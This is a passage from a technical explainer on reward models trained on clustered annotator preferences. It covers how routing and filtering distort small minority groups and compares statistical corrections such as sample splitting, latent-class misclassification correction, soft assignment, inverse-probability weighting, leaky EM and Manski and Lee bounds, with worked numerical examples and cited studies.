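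BIC would probably reject a small group's reward model even if the group were real. If each sub-model has 1,000 weights and the dataset has 50,000 comparisons, adding a sub-model raises the penalty by about 10,800, so the log-likelihood must improve by about 5,400 for BIC to accept it. A 1% group supplies 500 comparisons. Even if its own sub-model cut the loss on each from 2 to 0, the log-likelihood would improve by only 1,000.

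Less distinctive answers make the problem much harder. *Is adding more indicators to a latent class analysis beneficial or detrimental?* simulated yes-or-no questions that class members answered with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, or 0.7 and 0.3. With 0.7 and 0.3, the researchers couldn't match the fitted classes to the true ones in up to 74% of runs, depending on the setting, even though they started the fitting at the true values. Making answers more distinctive reduced these failures far more than adding people did. The smallest class was 20%, so minorities of 1% or 5% could well be harder to recover. The researchers recommend simulating the intended application when the sample size needed is unclear, which is the idea behind the planted-group test.

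In *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2022) compared how well clustering detects equal and unequal groups. They simulated 160 people with two normally distributed measurements and used *k*-means, counting the data as clustered if the silhouette score reached 0.5. When the group centers were four standard deviations apart, this test detected two equal groups in all runs, but groups of 10% and 90% in only 59% of runs. Soft clustering detected equal groups at smaller distances than *k*-means did, but both methods needed a distance of about five standard deviations to detect the 10% group. Because assigning everyone to the large group would be 90% accurate, Dalmaijer and colleagues counted accuracy as better than chance only above 90%.

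Researchers may also discard small classes by convention. *Heterogeneous profiles of self-directed learning competencies among post-2000s Chinese nursing students* required every class to contain at least 5% of the sample. *The impact of psychological user characteristics on adherence to an mHealth intervention* rejected a model whose smallest class had about five of 154 people. That was reasonable because five people provide little evidence and BIC also favored fewer classes. But a fixed 5% minimum would exclude a group of 2,000 people in a dataset of 100,000.

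### Auditing without names or demographic data

Tests that follow individuals require a way to link comparisons made by the same person, but a random code for each person is enough. The table shows what a developer can still do without these codes.

| Test | Needs person codes? | What remains possible without them |
|---|---|---|
| Fit for each person | Yes | Loss by topic or by pair of responses |
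| Gap between old and fresh comparisons | Yes, when routing people | When routing single comparisons, compare their loss in training with the loss on fresh ones routed by prompt |
| Selection term | Yes | Nothing equivalent |
| Split halves | Yes | Nothing equivalent |
| Random starts | No | Check whether the same comparisons stay together |
| Margin | No | Margins for single choices, which are weak evidence |
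| Counts of wins | No | The full test |
| Planted group | Only for simulated people | Track planted comparisons instead of planted people |

Without codes identifying who made each judgment, a developer can use the loss by topic to find that a sub-model handles medical questions badly, but not that it fails the same 2% of people on every topic. If several people judged each pair of responses, the developer can also compare the predicted split of opinion with the actual one, though even a perfect match would not show who disagrees with whom.

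The tests in the table don't need demographic data. Developers need it only to check whether a known group, such as older people or speakers of a particular language, has a higher loss on fresh comparisons. This check can reveal that a system serves the group badly, but it will miss groups that share values but not demographics, like the clusters of English-speaking annotators that Mohammadi and colleagues found.

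Testing whether demographics predict cluster membership can also require many people. *Statistical power of likelihood ratio and Wald tests in latent class models* calculated the sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting such a link, with two equally sized classes and six questions that separated them well. A large effect required 143 people, a medium one 527 and a small one 1,434. Unequal classes or less informative questions required more. A developer who finds no link between age and a 5% cluster among a few hundred annotators may have too small a sample to detect one.

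## Which corrections work, and what do they cost?

In the example of 90 majority and 10 minority members, routing by likelihood alone gave a minority sub-model that predicts A 31% of the time. This is close to the true 30% only because selecting choices and assigning people to the wrong group bias the estimate in opposite directions. A correction that removes only one of these errors can make the sub-model less accurate.

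### Training on fresh comparisons

Sample splitting removes the error from selected choices. Suppose each person makes ten comparisons, and the developer routes people on the first five and trains the sub-models on the other five. The minority cluster still has about 14.7 majority members and 8.4 minority members, but their fresh choices follow their usual rates:

$$\frac{14.7\times 0.7+8.4\times 0.3}{23.1}\approx 0.55$$

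The minority sub-model now predicts that its members slightly prefer A. This is correct for the 23 people in the cluster but wrong for the minority, so splitting reveals contamination that was not visible in the old estimate. The majority sub-model learns 0.69, almost the true rate, because only 2% of its members are assigned to the wrong cluster.

Splitting makes the routing less accurate, because each decision uses only half the comparisons. Routing by likelihood alone misassigns 16% of each group with five comparisons, but would misassign 10% with all ten. The developer can also swap the halves, routing on the second and training on the first, and average the two results. Every comparison then contributes to training, but each routing decision still uses only five.

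### Correcting for people in the wrong cluster

If the developer knows the make-up of the clusters, the two measured rates are enough to work out the groups' true rates. Let $a$ be the majority's rate of choosing A and $b$ the minority's. The minority cluster is 63.7% majority and the majority cluster is 2.1% minority, so

$$0.555=0.637\,a+0.363\,b$$

$$0.692=0.979\,a+0.021\,b$$

The solution is $a=0.70$ and $b=0.30$, the true values.

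The correction makes the estimate much noisier. Solving for the minority's rate gives $b\approx 2.86\times 0.555-1.86\times 0.692$, so an error of one percentage point in the minority cluster's measured rate becomes an error of almost three points in $b$. With 100 people, the standard error of $b$ is about 0.17, compared with 0.065 if the developer knew everyone's group. The correction would need about seven times as many people to match that precision.

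Social scientists have used similar corrections for two decades. In a three-step latent class analysis, a researcher fits classes to questionnaire answers, assigns each person to a class, and relates the classes to another variable, such as job satisfaction. *Estimating Latent Structure Models with Categorical Variables* (Bolck, Croon and Hagenaars, 2004) proposed a correction for the bias this procedure causes. Vermunt (2010) summarizes their result in *Latent Class Modeling with Covariates*, explaining that the uncorrected procedure understates how strongly the classes are related to other variables. The minority sub-model's rate of 0.55 shows this bias, because it makes the two groups look much more alike than they are.

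Bakk (2015), in *Contributions to bias adjusted stepwise latent class modeling*, explains the correction with a matrix $D$ that contains the probability of each assignment given a person's true class. In the example,

$$D=\begin{pmatrix}0.837&0.163\\0.163&0.837\end{pmatrix},\qquad D^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}1.242&-0.242\\-0.242&1.242\end{pmatrix}$$

To estimate the minority's rate, the developer uses weights from the inverse matrix, counting each person in the minority cluster 1.242 times and each person in the majority cluster −0.242 times. The weighted number of people is $28.6-18.6=10$, the true size of the minority. The weighted sum of each person's share of A choices is $15.9-12.9=3$, so the estimated rate is $3/10=0.3$. In this version, the developer doesn't need to know the group sizes in advance.

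The negative weights could cause trouble in a reward model. If the weights on some pair of responses add up to a negative number, training can keep lowering the loss by predicting those choices worse and worse. Vermunt also proposed a maximum-likelihood version without negative weights. It treats a person's cluster $s$ as an imperfect measurement of their true group $t$ and fits

$$P(s,z)=\sum_t P(t)\,P(z\mid t)\,P(s\mid t)$$

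where $z$ is the new outcome, here a fresh choice, and the last factor stays fixed at the estimated error rates. This version is probably easier to adapt to neural networks, because it is an ordinary mixture likelihood.

Both versions assume that, within a true group, the new outcome is unrelated to the answers used for assignment. Fresh comparisons meet this condition if everyone in the group has the same preferences, but the correction is only approximate if some members prefer B more strongly than others. The original comparisons can't meet the condition because they determined the assignment. If the developer applied the same weights to the original five comparisons, the minority's estimated rate of choosing A would be −0.52, which is impossible.

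### When the error rates are estimates

A developer has to estimate the error rates from a fitted model. If the developer uses the sub-models that hard assignment produced, whose rates are 0.76 and 0.31, they would estimate that routing misplaces 9% of the majority and 18% of the minority, when the real figure is 16% for both. Correcting with those estimates would give a minority rate of 0.49 and make the minority appear to be 19% of the population. The error rates should therefore come from a model fitted with soft assignment, which is also how latent class analysis usually fits its classes.

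Uncertainty about the error rates also carries over into the corrected estimates. Bakk, Oberski and Vermunt (2014) show in *Relating Latent Class Assignments to External Variables* that confidence intervals are too narrow if researchers treat the estimated error rates as known. They derive standard errors that account for this uncertainty. A developer could instead resample people and repeat the whole procedure each time, including the estimation of the error rates.

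Bakk tested the corrections on simulated questionnaires with three classes and six yes-or-no questions, and found that they performed well under conditions common in practice. In the hardest setting, class members gave their class's typical answer 70% of the time, as in the example here. Bakk calls this extremely low separation between classes. The smallest sample had 500 people, so good results there wouldn't guarantee good results with a minority of ten.

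Even if soft assignment can already estimate the groups' rates, the correction could still help. It would be most useful if everyone answered the same short set of screening comparisons. The developer could fit a small latent class model to those answers, estimate the model's error rates, and then train large reward models on the remaining comparisons. Nobody appears to have tested this on preferences between chatbot responses.

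### Soft assignment

Soft assignment avoids much of this work and doesn't require extra comparisons, although it still needs a sub-model for each group. Several preference methods use it, including EM-DPO. Its main drawback is the extra computation, because every sub-model trains on every record. With five sub-models, each refitting step processes five times as much data as it would with hard assignment.

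Soft assignment doesn't place individuals more accurately, though. Bakk gives the example of 20 people with identical answers, each with an 80% chance of belonging to class 1. Hard assignment puts all 20 in class 1 and misplaces four. Soft assignment gives each of the 16 people who belong to class 1 a weight of 0.2 in the wrong class, and each of the other four a weight of 0.8, for a total error of 6.4 people.

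In a correctly fitted mixture these errors balance out, but only for the comparisons used to calculate the shares. Suppose a developer calculates the shares from the first five comparisons in the 90-and-10 example and then trains on the next five. Majority members then supply 57% of the minority sub-model's training weight, and the sub-model learns a rate of 0.53. So combining soft assignment with sample splitting brings back the contamination. The developer should either recalculate the shares using all ten comparisons or apply the three-step correction.

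### Conditioning on having been selected

A developer can also keep the original comparisons and change the likelihood to account for the routing rule. For a person in cluster $k$ with choices $y_i$, the corrected likelihood is

$$P(y_i\mid \text{routed to }k)=\frac{\sum_g \pi_g f_g(y_i)}{\sum_g \pi_g \Pr(R_k\mid g)}$$

The numerator is the probability of this person's choices across all groups, and the denominator is the probability that the rule sends a record to cluster $k$. Like Heckman's two-step method, this accounts for selection, but it uses the exact rule instead of an estimated equation.

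Conditioning the likelihood on selection works well when a cluster contains only one group. For example, majority members who chose A in at least three of five comparisons chose it 77% of the time on average, and an ordinary likelihood would estimate that rate. The conditioned likelihood accounts for the exclusion of people with fewer A choices and gives an estimate of 70%. These records contain about half as much information as unselected ones, so the developer would need about twice as many people for the same precision.

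This correction fails for the mixed minority cluster. Everyone there made zero, one or two A choices, so the frequencies give the developer only two independent numbers. The developer needs three to work out the two groups' rates and how the cluster is split between them.

Combining the clusters solves this problem, because multiplying the conditioned likelihood by the probability of entering cluster $k$ cancels the denominator and leaves the ordinary mixture likelihood. A developer who still has everyone's comparisons should therefore use soft assignment. Conditioning on selection is mainly useful when only the selected records remain, for example in a public dataset whose publisher deleted the rest.

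### Weighting by the chance of being observed

When some data are missing, inverse-probability weighting uses the remaining records to represent the missing ones. A record that had a 50% chance of being kept counts twice.

In the earlier example of a loss filter, 100 people made one comparison each, and 66 chose A while 34 chose B. Suppose the filter keeps every A choice but only a random half of the B choices. Of the 83 comparisons left, 80% favor A. Counting each remaining B choice twice restores the original 66%.

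The method requires every record to have some chance of being kept. A strict filter that deletes all poorly fitting comparisons leaves none of them to reweight. Hard routing has the same problem, because it sends a given record to a given sub-model either always or never. The developer could keep a random sample of the records that the filter would delete, and note the probability of keeping each one. If that probability is very low, the estimates become noisy. At 5%, each remaining B choice would count 20 times, and in 17% of samples none of the 34 B choices would remain.

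Even when weighting works, it only restores the full dataset, including the ignored preferences. The developer still has to find the groups within those preferences.

In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of weighting on a related problem. Chatbot users sometimes copy a response they like, but they may also like responses they don't copy. They copy answers to factual questions more often than casual conversation. The researchers simulated this selective feedback using three datasets of rated responses. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained.

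| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Weighting made the model worse on one dataset and slightly better on another. Wang and colleagues point out that this method and similar ones treat every response without feedback as disliked.

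Their own method, ImplicitRM, estimates two probabilities for each response: that the user likes it, and that the user is inclined to give feedback. Suppose these are 0.6 and 0.3. A copy occurs with probability 0.18, so the chance of no copy is 0.82. If the user doesn't copy the response, the probability that they like it anyway is

$$\frac{0.6\times(1-0.3)}{0.82}\approx 0.51$$

Training then counts the response as 51% liked and 49% disliked. This is also soft assignment, but to hidden kinds of feedback instead of groups of people.

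ImplicitRM's guarantee holds only if these shares are correct, and data on copying alone doesn't establish that. If the two estimates were swapped, to 0.3 for liking and 0.6 for giving feedback, the predicted rate of copying would still be 0.18. As with Heckman's method, an excluded variable, in this case one that affects copying but not liking, could separate the two. The results are encouraging for missing feedback in general, but the study doesn't report how well the method works for small groups.

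### Giving everyone a small weight in every cluster

Kim and colleagues protect small clusters from overfitting with leaky EM, in which each user counts fully in their own cluster and with a weight of 0.05 in every other cluster. Their full method, PREC, also uses a shared encoder, which learns to describe robot movements from everyone's data before training on any preference labels. The shared traits in *SharedRep-RLHF* help small groups in a similar way.

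They tested each part on 30 simulated users with 50 or 100 labels each. The table gives the average satisfaction, from 0 to 1, of the worst-served 30% of users.

| Simulated robot | Neither part | Leak only | Encoder only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.555 | 0.545 | 0.565 | 0.574 |
| Ant | 0.132 | 0.141 | 0.146 | 0.165 |
| Hopper | 0.564 | 0.510 | 0.553 | 0.585 |
| Walker2d | 0.188 | 0.425 | 0.364 | 0.481 |

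With the encoder, the leak helped on all four robots, although most gains were small. Without the encoder, the leak made the worst-served users less satisfied on two of the four. So the leak is useful when added to a good shared representation, but it isn't a reliable correction by itself.

The leak can also make a small group's sub-model learn mostly from outsiders. Suppose a method sorts everyone correctly and the minority is 1% of people. For each minority member, who has a weight of 1, there are 99 outsiders with a weight of 0.05 each, or 4.95 in total, so outsiders supply 83% of the sub-model's training weight. If the minority chooses A 30% of the time and everyone else 70%, as before, the sub-model would predict that the minority chooses A 63% of the time. At this leak, outsiders outweigh any group smaller than about 4.8% of the population. A developer could avoid this by reducing the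 leak as a cluster collects more comparisons, since the risk of overfitting also falls.

Kim and colleagues also varied the number of labels per user on the Hopper robot. With 500 labels per user, training a separate model for each user gave the highest average satisfaction. With few labels, a single pooled model did best or nearly best for the worst-served users, but it became much worse for them as the number of labels grew from 100 to 500. Clustering therefore seems most useful when users have supplied enough labels to reveal their differences but too few to train a separate model for each user.

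### Putting fairness into the assignment rule

Instead of correcting the sub-models after routing, a developer can change what the routing rule tries to achieve. Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024), in *Friends in Unexpected Places*, did this for IFCA, the federated method that sends each device to the model with the lowest loss. Their version, Fair-FCA, chooses the model that minimizes

$$\gamma\,F_k+(1-\gamma)\,\Psi_k$$

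where $F_k$ is model $k$'s loss on the device's data and $\Psi_k$ measures unequal treatment of two demographic groups in those data. One version of $\Psi_k$ is the difference between the shares of men and women for whom the model predicts a high income. With $\gamma=1$, the rule is the same as IFCA's.

Suppose one model has a loss of 0.50 and a gap of 0.20, and another has a loss of 0.60 and a gap of 0.05. The rule selects the first model if $\gamma$ is above 0.6 and the second if $\gamma$ is below 0.6. A very low $\gamma$ is risky because a model that predicts the same thing for everyone has a gap of zero but is useless.

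In tests on synthetic and US census data, Yang and colleagues found that at $\gamma=0$ the method was about as fair as existing methods designed for fairness, and sometimes fairer. They also found that ordinary clustering methods had slightly larger racial gaps than a single shared model when predicting employment. Most states had few records of employed non-White people, and clustering widened the gaps because each cluster had less data to learn from.

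The rule would be hard to apply to individual annotators because it compares demographic groups within one device's data, and one annotator usually belongs to only one of those groups. It would make more sense if the developer routed whole countries or organizations. The rule also needs demographic labels.

### Collecting more labels from poorly served people

Most of these corrections reuse existing data. New comparisons can help more, especially if the developer asks the right people. In the 90-and-10 example, the developer could ask only the 23 people in the minority cluster for five more comparisons, then keep those who still fit the minority sub-model better across all ten. This would leave about 11 people and reduce the majority's share of the cluster from 64% to 30%. It would take about 115 new comparisons, instead of the 500 needed for everyone. But it wouldn't recover the minority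 members whom the first round sent to the majority cluster.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, published in October 2026, propose a more general way to choose whom to ask. They start with a language model that predicts every person's choices from a profile, then replace some of its predictions with the person's own answers. Their method, WAPA, uses three other language models to estimate where the predictions are wrong. The value of asking person $i$ about comparison $j$ is approximately

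$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M}\; w_i\,(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the estimated error, $M$ the number of comparisons per person, $w_i$ a priority set by the developer, and $U_i$ the estimated accuracy of the labels the system already has for that person. The constant $\varepsilon$ was 0.5. A lower $\rho$ directs more questions to people whom the system represents badly.

The main tests used synthetic people, and the researchers revealed existing labels instead of collecting new ones. Revealing 20% of the labels in the collection of African personas raised accuracy for the worst-served 10% from 77.0% to 87.5%, or to 81.8% when the researchers chose questions at random. Accuracy here is one minus the average squared error of the labels, and a revealed label counts as perfectly accurate.

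They then trained chatbots on the resulting labels. Averaged over everyone, WAPA with 20% of the true labels achieved 75% to 86% of the improvement that a full set of true labels would have brought over AI labels alone. For the worst-served 10%, WAPA was 0.7 to 1.3 points more accurate than BAL-PM, an existing method for choosing comparisons.

Most of WAPA's benefit seems to come from finding wrong labels, because the extra weight for poorly served people changed little. Lowering $\rho$ from 1 to −5, with equal priorities, raised accuracy for the worst-served 10% by less than 0.3 points. This is probably because the formula gives people similar weights unless their accuracies differ widely. If one person's accuracy is 0.82 and another's is 0.77, a question to the second person is only 1.26 times as valuable even at $\rho=-5$, so modest differences in estimated error matter more.

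Favoring a chosen group can also take questions away from others who need them. When Ding and colleagues doubled the priority of a randomly chosen 10% of people and left $\rho$ at 1, that group received over a third of the questions. Its accuracy rose by 9 to 10 points, but the worst-served people's accuracy fell.

WAPA may miss people whose preferences all the language models predict wrongly in the same way. Suppose every model gives a 95% chance that a person will prefer response A, but the person prefers B. The estimated error is about 0.05 and the real error is 0.90, so the method probably won't select that question. A developer could reserve part of the budget for randomly chosen questions, which would reveal some of these mistakes.

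### How much could the discarded comparisons change?

Sometimes the dropped choices are gone, and the developer doesn't know enough about the filter to reweight the rest. It is still possible to calculate how much the missing choices could matter. Suppose a filter dropped 12% of comparisons on some question, and 80% of the remaining ones favor A. If every dropped choice was B, overall support for A is

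$$0.88\times 0.80=0.704$$

If every dropped choice was A, it is

$$0.704+0.12=0.824$$

True support among all the comparisons therefore lies between 70.4% and 82.4%. The econometrician Charles Manski developed such worst-case bounds around 1990. They need no assumption about why data are missing, and their width always equals the share that is missing. Random sampling error adds further uncertainty.

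If the filter drops choices that contradict a model favoring A, the dropped comparisons probably favor A no more often than the kept ones do. Under that assumption, the upper limit falls from 82.4% to 80%.

The bounds are much less informative for a small group. Suppose the filter dropped 1,200 of 10,000 comparisons. A known group made 300 of the remaining comparisons and chose A in 90 of them. If any number of the dropped comparisons could have come from this group, its support for A could be anywhere from 6% to 86%. If the developer kept a record of who made the dropped comparisons, and only 60 came from the group, the range shrinks to between 25% and 42%. Keeping the person codes is therefore useful even when the developer deletes the choices.

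In 2009, the economist David Lee published bounds for randomized experiments in which more data remain under one condition than under the other. Suppose a developer randomly shows annotators one of two sets of instructions and collects 1,000 comparisons under each. After filtering, 880 comparisons remain under the first set, of which 704 favor A. Under the second, 800 remain, of which 560 favor A. Support for A is 10 percentage points higher under the first set, but some of that difference may come from the 80 extra comparisons that remain there.

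Lee's method removes 80 comparisons from the first condition in the two most extreme ways. Removing 80 choices of A leaves 78% support for A, and removing 80 choices of B leaves 88%. Support in the second condition is 70%, so the effect of the instructions is between 8 and 18 points. Manski's bounds for the same experiment run from −5.6 to 26.4 points, so they don't establish the direction of the effect.

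The narrower range holds only if every comparison that survives under the second set of instructions would also have survived under the first. It also describes only the comparisons that would survive under both sets. If the filter always removes a minority's choices, Lee's bounds provide no information about that minority.

### Comparing the repairs

Which repair suits a developer depends on what went wrong and what data remain. The last column of the table shows which repairs researchers have tried on preferences and which are proposals borrowed from other fields.

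| Repair | Main assumption | Extra data needed | Loss it addresses | Evidence on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample splitting | A person's choices are independent given their preferences | More comparisons per person | Distortion from selected choices | Proposal; used in a proof for federated learning |
| Misclassification correction | Error rates are accurate, and group members are alike | Fresh comparisons and many more people | Distortion from wrongly assigned people | Proposal from latent class analysis |
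| Soft assignment | The number and form of the sub-models are right | None, but more computation | Distortion from hard assignment | Tried, mostly on simulated or constructed preferences |
| Selection-conditioned likelihood | The routing rule is known, and each cluster holds one group | About twice as many people in the example | Distortion when other records are gone | Proposal from econometrics |
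| Inverse-probability weighting | Every record had a known chance of survival | A record of those chances | Ignored data | Tried on simulated feedback, with mixed results |
| Leaky EM | Other clusters' data are useful | None | Distortion from overfitting in small clusters | Tried on simulated robot users |
| Fairness-aware assignment | Each routed unit contains several demographic groups | Demographic labels | Poor service to known groups | Proposal; tested on census and synthetic data |
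| Targeted label collection | Other models can tell where labels are wrong | New labels, 20% of comparisons in the main test | Ignored or poorly represented people | Tried, mainly on synthetic people |
| Manski and Lee bounds | None for Manski; selection in one direction for Lee | Number of dropped comparisons | None, but they limit the possible effect of ignored data | Proposal from econometrics |
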